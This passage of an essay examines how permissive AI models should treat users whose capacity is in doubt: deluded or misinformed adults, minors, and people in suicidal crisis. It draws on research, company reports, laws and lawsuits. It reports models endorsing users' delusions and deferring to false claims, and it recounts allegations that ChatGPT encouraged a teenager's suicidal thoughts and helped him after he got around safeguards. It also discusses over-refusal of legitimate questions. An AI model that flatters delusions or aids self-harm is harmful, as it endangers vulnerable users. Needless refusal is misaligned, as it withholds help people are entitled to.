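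An assistant that challenged wives who resign would therefore insult many women based on a stereotype. A maker would likewise insult Miriam by dismissing her wish for an assistant that refuses sexual requests as a product of her upbringing. But in Claire's case, the assistant could mention that some employers offer carers leave or shorter hours, which gives her another option without judging her marriage.

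### What can a model tell from text?

The doctor in Appelbaum's case can ask the woman to explain things in her own words, call her family and come back another day, whereas an assistant often has only a few typed lines to judge from.

Models do fairly well when clinicians have already examined the person. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment*, Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues (2026) gave three models summaries of 234 people whom Turkish courts had referred for assessment. The best model matched the medical board's recommendation 86.3% of the time, but recommending full guardianship for everyone would have matched it 65.8% of the time. The models did worst on a milder category, for people who ask for a guardian because of age or illness. They got only about 30% of those cases right and mostly recommended full guardianship instead,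 which would take away too much freedom. The summaries didn't record whether the person had asked for help, which partly explains these errors.

The summaries also contained diagnoses and examination findings, which a chatbot rarely has. *CogBench* (2025) tested models on recorded speech. It describes a model that labelled a healthy speaker as impaired, and warns that models can also miss impairment in people who still speak fluently. Typed messages provide even less evidence, because odd spelling could come from dementia, dyslexia or typing in a moving vehicle.

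Longer conversations give models more evidence, but models respond to it very differently. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day, from a simulated man who was gradually becoming psychotic. Claude Haiku 4.5 began treating the conversation as a clinical matter on day 3, which the researchers considered premature. GPT-5.1 Instant first did so on day 7 and did so consistently from day 21, but it never suggested that he take a break from the chatbot. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, never recognised the problem. The study included no healthy user with strange but harmless ideas, so it can't show how often an early alarm would be false.

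A model can also detect a problem without acting on it. Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delusion*, simulated distressed users in two versions, one with a delusion and one without. Six models detected the distress about equally often in both versions, but suggested outside help up to 4.5 times less often when the user was deluded. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 endorsed the delusion to some degree in fewer than 5% of replies, compared with 41% for a large Llama model and 53 to 61% for three smaller open models. Developers often build uncensored models from open models like these, though the study didn't test any uncensored versions.

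### Capable but misinformed

Far more users are misinformed than deluded. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) turned about 13,000 claims into requests that ranged in forcefulness from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations. Models that reason before answering failed to challenge 26 to 42% of the false claims, and 37 to 70% when the user demanded an article. So the models deferred most to the users who sounded most certain, who are not necessarily the best informed.

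*MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) collects questions from an online forum where doctors corrected the patient's assumptions instead of answering directly. On 100 of these questions, GPT-5 addressed a false assumption 88% of the time but still went along with the original question 73% of the time. In one example, a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin has a red, injured toe and asks how to remove a splinter. GPT-5 warns her that diabetic feet can become infected quickly and that she shouldn't remove the splinter herself if the toe is red, then explains how to remove it.

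The researchers count the instructions as a failure because she needs someone to examine her in person. Someone who accepts the presumption of capacity could call the reply a success, since it gives her the relevant fact and leaves the decision to her. Who is right depends partly on whether she takes in the warning. Physicians reviewed ten replies in which GPT-5 had corrected an assumption, and in three of them the correction made up 5% or less of the text. A warning that short is easy to miss in a long list of instructions.

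Correcting people more often also produces wrong corrections. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) found that systems designed to catch false assumptions also reject true ones, because they treat whatever they can't prove as false. Most questions rest on true assumptions, so a model that challenges them too readily will mostly bother people who were right.

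### Mistakes in both directions

A rough calculation shows why it is sensible for an assistant to presume that users have capacity. Suppose a detector catches 90% of people who lack capacity and wrongly flags 5% of those who have it, which is probably better than any current model could do from a chat. If 100 of 10,000 users making a serious decision lacked capacity, the detector would flag 90 of them and 495 people who have capacity, so only about 15% of its flags would be correct. On a hospital ward where 48% of patients lacked capacity, about 94% of its flags would be correct.

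An assistant that overrode everyone it flagged would protect at most 90 people and wrong 495. One that always presumed capacity would wrong nobody in this way, but it would fail all 100 people who needed protection. Presuming capacity therefore does harm too, but it is defensible because overriding everyone flagged does so much damage.

The calculation changes if the assistant responds to a warning sign with a question or a relevant fact instead of overriding anyone, because the 495 capable people then lose only a few seconds each. Doctors can't always stop there. *Ditching Decision-Making Capacity* describes the standard account as "binary" and "authority-entailing", meaning that a patient either has capacity or lacks it, and the answer determines who has the final say. An assistant isn't taking over anyone's decisions, so it can respond to a doubt about a person's capacity without deciding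 whether they have it.

### What full deference leaves out

Like the law, a permissive assistant presumes that people can decide for themselves and doesn't take a foolish request as proof that they can't. The law lets evidence overturn that presumption, but an assistant that always complies will carry out the next request whatever the user has just revealed about her state of mind.

Full deference also drops the duties that make it fair to presume someone can decide. The Act requires people to help someone decide before concluding that he can't. In medicine, a patient's consent is valid only if she has received the relevant information, including the risks and the alternatives. If an assistant gives the woman with the red toe only instructions for removing a splinter, it treats her as capable of deciding but withholds the information she needs to decide well.

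Defenders of permissive design could reply that this holds assistants to a doctor's standard. A shopkeeper also presumes that his customers have capacity, and nobody expects him to check that they appreciate the dangers of a ladder. The reply is fair for most requests, including Claire's letter. But doctors have extra duties because they know things their patients don't and their patients rely on them. Someone who asks an assistant about insulin relies on it in much the same way, whatever its maker says in the terms of service.

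Capacity also gives a patient more power to refuse treatment than to demand it. The woman with the ulcer can stop her surgeons from amputating, but she couldn't make them amputate a healthy foot. Similarly, when a user tells an assistant to stop suggesting that she see a doctor, she is refusing advice, and the case for obeying her is strong. If she asks for a plan to treat gangrene at home, her capacity to decide doesn't by itself oblige anyone to provide it.

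## Should a permissive assistant treat minors as adults?

The presumption that people can make their own decisions applies to adults. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act mostly applies from the age of 16, and parents can overrule a six-year-old about bedtime without first assessing her reasoning. An assistant that never considers age has no such threshold, so it gives a 10-year-old using her father's account whatever it would give him.

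Cigarette vending machines in English pubs also treated children as adults, since they served anyone with the right coins. People objected to this equal treatment, and the government banned the machines in 2011 largely because children were using them.

### Why theories of freedom make an exception for children

Mill says his principle applies only to people "in the maturity of their faculties". He thinks those who still need looking after need protection from their own actions as well as from other people. His reason is largely that society has the whole of childhood to educate people to run their own lives, and is mostly to blame if it fails.

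In the same passage, Mill extends the exception to entire societies he considered backward, and defends despotism over "barbarians" if it improves them. People have also used claims of immaturity as an excuse for ruling over adults, so an exception for children needs a reason that is specific to children.

In "What Is a Child?" (1999), the philosopher Tamar Schapiro asks why a child's choices don't have the same standing as an adult's. She follows Kant, who thought we should respect people's choices because they are the person's own. She answers that people need settled principles for deciding between their conflicting impulses, and a young child is still working hers out. An eight-year-old who declares herself a vegetarian on Monday and asks for a sausage on Tuesday is trying out a way of being a person, not being hypocritical. Schapiro thinks this is much of what play is for.

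This account also limits what adults may do. Because they should be helping the child become independent, they must not keep her dependent and should let her make the decisions she already can. The account therefore gives more support to guardrails that explain things and loosen with age than to ones that simply hide things. But it doesn't settle where childhood ends, since many 15-year-olds have steadier principles than many 40-year-olds.

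A few writers reject the exception altogether. John Holt argued in *Escape from Childhood* (1974) that adult rights should be available to children of any age who want them. The American Library Association's position is milder: it opposes restricting library use by age and leaves parents to guide their own children's reading. The maker of a permissive assistant could make the same argument, and it is a good one when a teenager only wants information. It is weaker for conversation, because an assistant, unlike a library, can keep a lonely 13-year-old company at night or play the part of her boyfriend.

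### A gradual change or a line at 18?

The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989) generally counts everyone under 18 as a child, but it requires governments to respect parents' guidance where it fits the child's "evolving capacities", and to give a child's views more weight as she matures. It also gives children a right to seek information. The United States, where most of the best-known chatbot companies are based, has signed the convention but never ratified it.

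English law took a similar approach in *Gillick* (1985). Victoria Gillick, who had several daughters, objected to government guidance that let doctors, in exceptional cases, give girls under 16 contraceptive advice and treatment without their parents' consent. The House of Lords ruled against her by three to two. Lord Scarman held that the parents' right to decide gives way once a child has enough understanding and intelligence to make up her own mind about the matter. So a girl of 15 may be able to consent to the pill but not to a complicated operation.

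Later judgments restricted this by letting English courts overrule a competent minor who refuses life-saving treatment, so her agreement counts for more than her refusal. Nearly the reverse is true for adults like the woman with the ulcer. The courts seem to treat a minor's competence more as a way to get help than as a right to be left alone.

A doctor can question a girl in person, while an assistant usually can't tell whether she would pass Lord Scarman's test. But giving information is less serious than giving treatment. If some 15-year-olds can consent to the pill, it would be odd to keep all of them from reading how it works. *Gillick* is therefore a good reason for an assistant to answer a teenager's questions about contraception, but not to flirt with her or to stop mentioning doctors because she has told it to.

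### Whose values replace the child's?

When an assistant doesn't simply follow a child's wishes, it follows somebody else's. Parents are the obvious candidates. They know the child and are legally responsible for her, and families differ on sex, religion and homework, but some children need help because of their parents.

Companies could also decide how assistants treat minors. OpenAI argues in *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* (2026) that responsibility should not fall primarily on parents or young people, and that companies should build in safeguards by default. This is sensible, since most people leave settings alone, but it also makes one company's view of adolescence the starting point for millions of families. A legislature has a better claim to decide, because voters can replace its members, but it might use its authority to stop teenagers from reading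 about homosexuality or abortion.

A parent and a teenager can want different things even over homework. ChatGPT lets a parent set Study Hours, during which a teenager's new chats begin in a tutoring mode that gives hints instead of answers. The teenager can leave this mode by deleting "@study" from her message. Testers from the nonprofit Common Sense Media considered this a failure, but *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it is deliberate, and that it consulted education experts and teenagers first. A parent who set the hours presumably wanted them kept. OpenAI has put the teenager's freedom ahead of the parent's wishes, which may be right, but is a judgement about how to bring up children.

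A permissive assistant makes that kind of judgement all the time. Suppose Miriam, the religious user who wants to keep sexual material out of her life, has a 12-year-old daughter. An assistant that gives the girl whatever she asks for sides with her whenever she and her mother disagree. Holt might approve, but Miriam would not consider the assistant neutral.

### OpenAI's rules for teenagers

OpenAI has published more about its rules for minors than many companies have. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), from December of that year, sets out four commitments for users aged 13 to 17:

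- to put their safety first, even where it conflicts with other goals
- to encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help
- to treat teenagers as teenagers, without condescending to them or treating them as adults
- to set clear expectations

The model should take extra care with subjects such as self-harm, romantic or sexual role-play, body image, dangerous activities, and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. OpenAI consulted the American Psychological Association on an early draft. The minimum age of 13 matches a 1998 American privacy law that requires parental consent before online services collect a younger child's data, so it probably has little to do with a theory of maturity.

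These rules apply only if the company knows or guesses who is a teenager. Since January 2026, OpenAI has used a model that predicts users' ages from signals such as their stated age, the age of the account, the times of day they are active and the subjects they discuss. The company said in December that when it wasn't confident of a user's age, it would apply the under-18 rules and let adults prove their age.

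How cautious to be depends on how bad each mistake is, as it did with the question about fasting. If leaving a minor unprotected is nine times as bad as restricting an adult by mistake, restricting a user does less damage on average when the chance that the user is a minor is above 10%. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%. An assistant that never considers age restricts nobody, even when a user is almost certainly a minor because she has just said she is in seventh grade. That policy makes sense only if leaving minors unprotected does them no harm, or if restricting them is wrong in itself, as Holt might say.

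On 18 August 2026, OpenAI began introducing ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections and features that it switches on for accounts it believes belong to minors. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT for Teens* that the chatbot should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence, call itself a friend or imply that it has feelings. Teenagers get more reminders to take breaks, and parents who link an account can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable. They can also receive alerts about suicide, self-harm, violence and, since September, eating disorders.

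Other companies have drawn the line elsewhere. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations in November 2025.

### How well do the protections work?

OpenAI published its first scores for under-18s in *GPT-5.6* (2026), its report on models it released on 6 August. A score of 1 would mean that every reply met the standard for teenagers.

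| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.977 | 0.987 |
| Sexual content | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.937 | 0.921 |
| Gore | 0.832 | 0.872 |
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous activities | 0.725 | 0.865 |
| Eating disorders | 0.635 | 0.808 |

The August model therefore fell short in about one in five replies about eating disorders. OpenAI deliberately picked hard cases, so this is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT goes wrong in ordinary use. OpenAI says none of the differences between these models was statistically significant. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its next major model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories and improved most on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities.

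The fullest outside test is *ChatGPT for Teens*, published in October 2026 by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute. The institute tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts in July and early August, then repeated the tests after the launch, using more than 4,000 prompts in all. It rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a particular kind of professional or some other source of medical help. After the launch, ChatGPT gave such a resource for 74% of the 201. The new mode probably accounts for little of the shortfall, since the figure before the launch was 77%, a difference of about six prompts.

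The share of replies that named a hotline fell further, from 33% to 23%, while the share that suggested talking to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. The institute acknowledges that changes to the underlying model could explain some of this. OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model during the first round of testing and released GPT-6 Astra during the second.

OpenAI's high score on self-harm is compatible with these results because OpenAI mainly checks whether a reply breaks its safety rules, while the institute also checked whether the reply directed the teenager to help. A kind, sensible reply that never mentions a hotline or a doctor could pass OpenAI's test and fail the institute's. The institute found that ChatGPT generally refused sexual role-play and didn't give instructions for self-harm. These refusals were among the protections that worked best, and a permissive assistant leaves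 them out.

Parental alerts did much worse. Testers set up more than a dozen new teenage accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and talked openly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour. No parent received an alert. Older accounts, on which testers had discussed these subjects for weeks, produced four alerts in all, one of which arrived three days after the first serious disclosure.

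OpenAI replied that an alert can be sent only once two accounts have been linked for about three hours. It told ABC News (*Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*, 2026) that most of the testing may have finished before then, which would make the findings inaccurate. The institute checked, found that some of its accounts had been linked for longer, and stood by its conclusion. OpenAI's explanation therefore covers only part of the result. The delay also means that a parent who links an account because she is worried about her child that night may not get an alert until the next day.

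The institute tested age prediction on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and sometimes said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age, but OpenAI never moved the accounts to the teenage version.

According to Fried, OpenAI says that predicting a user's age can take up to two weeks and deliberately relies on several signals. It says users get some extra protection in the meantime, though less than in ChatGPT for Teens. The test lasted seven days, so the accounts might have switched in the second week. OpenAI also has good reason not to rely on a single statement, since the user may be a novelist trying out a child's voice. But it had promised to apply the under-18 rules whenever it wasn't confident about a user's age, and it can hardly be confident that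 someone who keeps saying she is 13 is an adult.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* states that the institute takes money from philanthropy and industry, including some of the companies it evaluates, and has full editorial independence. ABC News reports that OpenAI is among Common Sense Media's funders. Any influence from this money should favor OpenAI, so it is no reason to discount a harsh rating. But a group that campaigns for children has its own reasons to warn of danger, and the institute didn't measure how often its testers agreed with one another.

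Common Sense Media (2025) found that Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, like ChatGPT, consistently failed to recognise mental health conditions in teenagers. On its *Youth AI Safety Institute* page, the group rates Claude a moderate risk overall and the looser Grok unacceptable.

### What the law requires

Since January 2026, California has regulated companion chatbots, meaning those that can meet a user's social needs. An operator that knows a user is a minor must disclose that the chatbot is an AI, remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit material.

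These rules depend on what a company "knows" about a user's age, so a company that never considers age has fewer duties than one that does. This gives companies a reason not to check. Another California law, passed in 2025, partly closes this gap. From 2027, it requires operating systems and app stores to tell apps roughly how old a user is, and it treats an app that receives this signal as knowing the user's approximate age. The Youth AI Safety Institute expects a further California law to require companies to turn off personalised advertising for teenagers.

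In October 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed going further by banning AI companions for minors and making companies verify ages. Common Sense Media warns that an executive order would stop states from passing their own laws to protect children from unsafe AI. The order President Trump signed in December 2025 directs officials to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directs them to draft a federal law that would override such laws but leave child safety protections alone.

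The EU's AI Act prohibits systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age in ways likely to cause significant harm. The rule applies whether or not the company knew a particular user's age, but it covers only serious manipulation, so an assistant that merely answers a child's questions too frankly would not violate it.

### The costs of protecting teenagers

Some adults will lose out when a company tries to identify minors. ChatGPT has over a billion weekly users. If 900 million of them are adults and the system misjudges the age of 1% of those adults, it will put nine million adults under rules meant for children. They can lift these restrictions by proving their age to an outside verification company. Sam Altman has admitted that asking adults for identification compromises their privacy but considers the tradeoff worthwhile, though adults who discuss private matters with ChatGPT,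 such as an affair, may disagree.

Age prediction also affects the privacy of people it judges correctly. To find the teenagers, a company has to analyse when every user is online and what they talk about. The teenagers themselves don't gain much privacy, because OpenAI trains its models on their conversations unless they or their parents opt out, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute.

Alerts to parents reduce teenagers' privacy. One of the institute's invented users was a 14-year-old whose mother was dead and whose father was abusive, so an alert would presumably have gone to the father. Linking accounts is voluntary, and teenagers can unlink at any time. This protects some of them from abusive parents, but it also lets a girl who is hiding an eating disorder switch the alerts off.

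In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would withhold practical information about weapons from under-18s (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). The rule applies even where there is no sign of violent intent (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*), so a 16-year-old who competes in shooting for her county will have to ask her coach instead.

Health and sexuality matter more, because many teenagers have nobody at home they can ask. A boy who thinks he may be gay and whose parents would throw him out has a strong claim to a private, accurate answer. The available evidence on ChatGPT is fairly reassuring. The institute was looking for faults, but found ChatGPT's advice on puberty, family conflict and coming out generally appropriate. The institute's accounts were all in the San Francisco area, though, and a company might restrict more where the government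 wants it to.

OpenAI's scores can't settle this, because all six categories cover only replies that give a teenager too much. An assistant that refused to discuss sex at all with under-18s could probably score well on sexual content. OpenAI measures unnecessary refusals in general and could publish the same figure for teenagers. Without that figure, outsiders can see whether the protections are getting stricter, but not whether they are blocking the boy's question.

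Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* that these experts want OpenAI to prove it can be trusted before they accept such a product. The product may also give parents false reassurance, since a mother who believes that ChatGPT will alert her may check on her son less often. A permissive assistant at least doesn't give her that impression, provided that its maker is honest about what it is.

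### Age and the home computer

An uncensored model on a home computer has no user account, date of birth or record of when its user is usually awake, unless somebody adds them. It can't check an identity document, and no company staff are monitoring it who could alert a parent. A 13-year-old who can follow two lines of instructions can probably install one. California's rules for companion chatbots apply to operators, and the child may be the only operator of a model installed this way.

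The model can still infer a child's age from what she types. ChatGPT identified a 13-year-old this way, and a good open model could presumably do the same. Its maker could train it to explain things more simply to children, or to refuse sexual role-play with anyone who says she is 13. Adults would lose almost nothing, since they could avoid the refusal by not claiming to be children. The refusal would still be a guardrail, though, and a child who wanted to get around it would soon learn not to mention her age.

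Parents have more control over the computer than the maker does. They can limit what their daughter installs, or write a system prompt for the family's model, though she can delete the prompt if she can edit the settings. Hartford argues that a model should obey the person who owns the computer. On most family computers that would mean obeying the parents rather than doing whatever the child types.

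A local model also avoids some of the drawbacks of protecting minors. It sends no transcripts to a company, shows no advertisements and never misclassifies an adult as a teenager. For the boy who can't ask at home, it could be the most private way to get an answer if his parents don't look at the computer, though the answer would still need to be right.

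## What does deference mean for a person in crisis?

An adult's wishes can also change within hours. Suppose Tom, who is 34, tells an assistant at two in the morning that his partner has left and he wants to die. He asks for information that would help him do it. A fully permissive assistant would provide it, whereas most ordinary assistants would decline and give him the number of a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States and Canada or Samaritans on 116 123 in Britain and Ireland.

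The law presumes Tom can make his own decisions. He might also pass a doctor's test of capacity, since none of the four abilities it measures concerns how long he has wanted something. But the argument for doing as he asks holds only if he has made up his mind. If his wish is part of a crisis that will be over by the weekend, acting on it sacrifices everything else he wants for a wish that lasted one night.

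### How quickly people act

For *The Duration of the Suicidal Process* (2009), Deisenhammer, Ing and colleagues interviewed 82 patients at a hospital in Innsbruck within three days of a suicide attempt. Nearly half (47.6%) said that ten minutes or less had passed between the first thought of suicide in that episode and the attempt. 74.4% said that ten minutes or less had passed between the decision and the attempt.

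Other studies found somewhat longer times. Means Matter's *When?*, from a Harvard project on suicide prevention, describes a study of people who had nearly died. About 24% of them acted within five minutes of deciding, and another 47% within an hour. In India, Kattimani, Sarkar and colleagues, in *Duration of suicide process among suicide attempters*, found a median of 30 minutes among about 320 people, with the middle half between five minutes and two hours. ScienceAlert reports research suggesting that time seems to pass very slowly during a suicidal crisis, so these times may not feel short to the person.

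Acting quickly doesn't prove that a wish was unsettled, because people can act quickly on wishes they have held for years. Two-thirds of the Innsbruck patients had attempted suicide before, so for some of them the ten minutes followed a long history. Those who took longer than ten minutes scored higher on a scale of suicidal intent. *The Impact of Attempted Suicide on Young Adults*, a study of British students, includes one whose attempts tended to follow months of build-up. All these studies rely on the memories of survivors, who may differ from those who died.

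Evidence of ambivalence is more relevant. In *Exploring the ambivalence model of suicidality among Iranian patients*, 12 of 15 people interviewed after an attempt called the decision sudden, and they still had doubts when they made it. Eleven felt anxious, sad and stressed after deciding, and only two felt relieved. The sample is tiny, but the Innsbruck study offers some support. Of its 82 patients, 63 had contact with somebody between the first thought and the attempt, usually by phone with a partner, relative or friend. Sixteen of them said they wanted to die, and 25 felt they had at least hinted at it.

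People who tell someone they want to die aren't always hoping to be stopped. But if Tom wants to die and also wants someone to talk him out of it, an assistant that supplies the information defers only to the wish he typed as a request.

### What happens when someone is stopped

Richard Seiden's "Where Are They Now?" (1978) traced 515 people who were stopped from suicide at the Golden Gate Bridge between 1937 and 1971. About 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes. This suggests that most people who attempt suicide have not settled on dying, since stopping them once would then only delay their deaths. Most of the rest had died by suicide, a far higher share than in the general population, so the group was still at risk. Seiden may also have missed some deaths, and the people who were stopped were perhaps less determined than those who were not.

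Owens, Horrocks and House (2002) later combined studies of people whom hospitals had treated for self-harm, and found that more than 5% had died by suicide after nine years. The figure is close to Seiden's, although this review doesn't depend on anyone having been stopped, and not all of the patients had meant to die when they harmed themselves.

Barriers at places where many suicides happen provide another test of whether a wish to die is settled, because a person with a settled wish could go somewhere else. *Impact of interventions at frequently used suicide locations* (Too, Shin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 17 studies. Where authorities had restricted access, deaths at the site fell by 91%, and deaths at similar sites nearby hardly changed. For deaths at other kinds of site, the best estimate was a 19% increase, but the plausible range ran from a 10% fall to a 58% rise, so some people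 may have gone elsewhere.

The review found no detectable change in the total number of suicides. The places where barriers are built account for a small share of suicides, so even a barrier that saved everyone it stopped might not detectably change the total. We can't tell from the data whether a barrier saves nearly everyone it stops or only some of them.

The Golden Gate Bridge now has a safety net. KTVU's *Golden Gate Bridge suicide prevention net a success two years in* reports that deaths there averaged 22 a year before the net, then fell to eight in 2024 and four in 2025. BMJ Group's *Findings highlight the importance of barriers to prevent suicides by jumping* (2025) notes that the researchers who studied the net could not check whether people had gone elsewhere.

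Steeg, Ledden and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, looked at 20 reviews covering 179 studies and concluded that several ways of limiting access to lethal means work. But they rated 12 of the reviews as critically low in quality. *Systematic review of the impact of interventions changing access to lethal means* (2025) found no high-quality randomised trials, though it is hard to see how anyone could ethically run one on barriers.

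A barrier makes one way of dying harder without detaining anyone or arguing with them, and that often seems to be enough to prevent a death. An assistant that declines to help Tom interferes with him about as little. The comparison is imperfect, because another website takes seconds to open while another bridge may be miles away, and none of these studies tested chatbots. But the evidence on barriers makes it hard to assume that Tom would find a way to die whatever the assistant said.

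### The case for deferring

Some choices to die are carefully considered. Suppose Helen is 71 and has motor neurone disease, and has talked for a year with her doctor and her daughters about the point at which she would want to die. None of the research on ten-minute decisions describes her. If an assistant gives her the same paragraph it would give Tom, she could fairly complain that it has not read what she wrote.

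The psychiatrist Thomas Szasz went much further. In *Fatal Freedom* (1999), he argued that adults have a right to end their lives and that the state should not use force to stop them. He thought calling a wish to die a symptom was mostly a way to avoid taking it seriously. He has a point about circular reasoning. If we judge Tom unable to decide only because he wants to die, then nobody could ever make that choice competently, and Helen's year of discussion would make no difference.

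English law sometimes allows doctors to defer to a patient's choice even after a suicide attempt. In 2007, a 26-year-old woman in Norwich refused life-saving treatment in hospital and had written a letter explaining her wishes. Her doctors assessed her, judged that she had capacity and let her die, and a coroner later found that they had acted lawfully. Some psychiatrists thought her history of mental illness should have raised more doubt. The law allowed her to refuse treatment, but helping someone else die by suicide is still a crime, with a maximum sentence of 14 years.

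Overriding people can also hurt them. Jordan and McNiel (2020) found that psychiatric patients who felt coerced into hospital were more likely to attempt suicide after they left. Coercion may not be the cause, since doctors are more likely to force admission on people who are already in greater danger. But a frightening admission may plausibly make someone less willing to ask for help again.

Fear of the consequences keeps people from disclosing suicidal thoughts. Blanchard and Farber (2020) surveyed 66 therapy clients who had hidden such thoughts from their therapists. About 70% said they feared practical consequences, above all involuntary hospitalization. If an assistant answers every mention of suicide with the same script, its users may learn not to mention it, and then the assistant can't respond to the danger. People who have suicidal thoughts but don't intend to act on them would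 also lose a place to talk.

This is a strong argument against scripts and against alerting other people too readily, but a much weaker one for full compliance. Someone who hides suicidal thoughts from a therapist because he fears being hospitalized wants to talk without losing control of his life, and an assistant can let him do that without helping him die.

### What assisted-dying laws require

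Several countries and American states let doctors help some people die, so their laws show what legislators wanted to know before deferring to a wish to die.

Oregon's law has been in force since 1997. Two doctors must agree that the patient is an adult capable of deciding and has a terminal illness likely to kill her within six months. She has to ask twice in person, normally at least 15 days apart, and once in writing before witnesses. Her doctors must tell her about the alternatives, including hospice care and pain control, and refer her to a psychiatrist or psychologist if they suspect a disorder is impairing her judgement. She can change her mind at any time. About a third of people who receive a prescription under the law never use it.

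Canada also accepts some patients who are not close to death, but their assessment has to last at least 90 days. In 2024, its parliament postponed until March 2027 a plan to include people whose only condition is a mental illness.

The Netherlands comes closest to deferring. Its euthanasia law has no fixed waiting period and covers psychiatric suffering, which was the basis for 219 of 9,958 reported cases in 2024. But the doctor must be convinced that the request is voluntary and well considered, that the suffering is unbearable with no prospect of improvement, and that no reasonable alternative remains. An independent doctor must also see the patient.

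These laws don't purely respect choices. A healthy adult can't qualify in Oregon however long she has wanted to die, and Szasz disliked such laws because they leave the decision with doctors. Still, all three laws defer to the person at the end of a process. A permissive assistant defers without that process, and it couldn't carry out most of it, because it has no second doctor and often can't know what Tom will say in two weeks.

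The assistant can still explain the law where Helen lives, help her prepare questions for her doctor, and talk with her about what she is afraid of. An assistant that refused to discuss assisted dying at all would treat a lawful, considered decision as an emergency.

### How many people tell an assistant

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* put this at about 1.2 million people at the time. ChatGPT has since passed a billion weekly users, so the same share would now be about 1.5 million.

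OpenAI warns that such conversations are hard to detect and that the estimate could change significantly. Its detection has to tolerate some false alarms, and it can also miss people at risk. *Rapid intensification of suicide risk preceding suicidal behavior* (2023) reports that perhaps half of the people who attempt suicide deny having thought about it or planned it beforehand, so many of them would have given an assistant nothing to detect the week before.

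The same document reports an automated test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The test judged that an updated GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. Clinicians who compared replies found 52% fewer undesirable ones from the updated model than from GPT-4o. OpenAI deliberately used hard cases, as it did for its teenager scores. It wrote both the standard and the test, and clinicians judging replies agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time. The 91% therefore measures how well the model follows OpenAI's rules, and clinicians would dispute some of those judgements.

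In an outside study, McBain and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation RAND put 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, 100 times each. Clinicians had sorted the questions by how dangerous a direct answer would be. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the safest questions and never directly answered the most dangerous ones, but none of the three clearly distinguished between the middle levels. Gemini was much less likely than the other two to answer directly at any level. These models are now old, but judgement matters most at the middle levels, because they include questions from worried relatives and people looking for treatment.

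California's rules for companion chatbots also require a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, which must include referring them to a crisis service. This requirement protects adults as well as teenagers.

### The Garcia and Raine cases

Two lawsuits over the deaths of teenagers have shaped this debate. In both, the plaintiffs make claims about a chatbot's design as well as what it wrote.

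Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024. She alleged that her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide because of extensive and deeply intimate conversations with Character.AI's chatbots, as Harrison Dupré (2026) recounts in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. The companies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that the First Amendment protects chatbot output. In May 2025, the judge said she was not yet prepared to hold that the output was speech, and let most of the claims go ahead. She also allowed Garcia to treat the app as a product, at least for claims about its design.

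The parties then settled, so no jury decided whether the chatbots caused Sewell's death. Harrison Dupré reports that Character.AI entered bankruptcy in October 2026 and is looking for a buyer. The company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds".

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that over several months ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him practical help. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm but the company didn't intervene.

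In its answer that November, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death. It said that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use, including by getting around its safeguards. No court had yet tested either side's account. OpenAI had separately acknowledged in August that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

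The argument about terms of use, which resembles Hartford's view that users are responsible for what they do with a model, is weakest when the user is in crisis. A rule against using a product for self-harm protects the company, but the people who break it are the ones it is supposed to protect, and a 16-year-old in crisis is unlikely to be thinking about a contract.

In their amended complaint, the Raines also criticise a change to OpenAI's rules. They allege that the company had once told its models to refuse to discuss suicide, but in 2024 told them to stay in the conversation so that the user would feel heard. In the family's view, this kept Adam talking to a machine when it should have stopped. They object partly that ChatGPT was too involved, whereas defenders of permissive design sometimes assume that critics want an assistant to be warmer and more involved.

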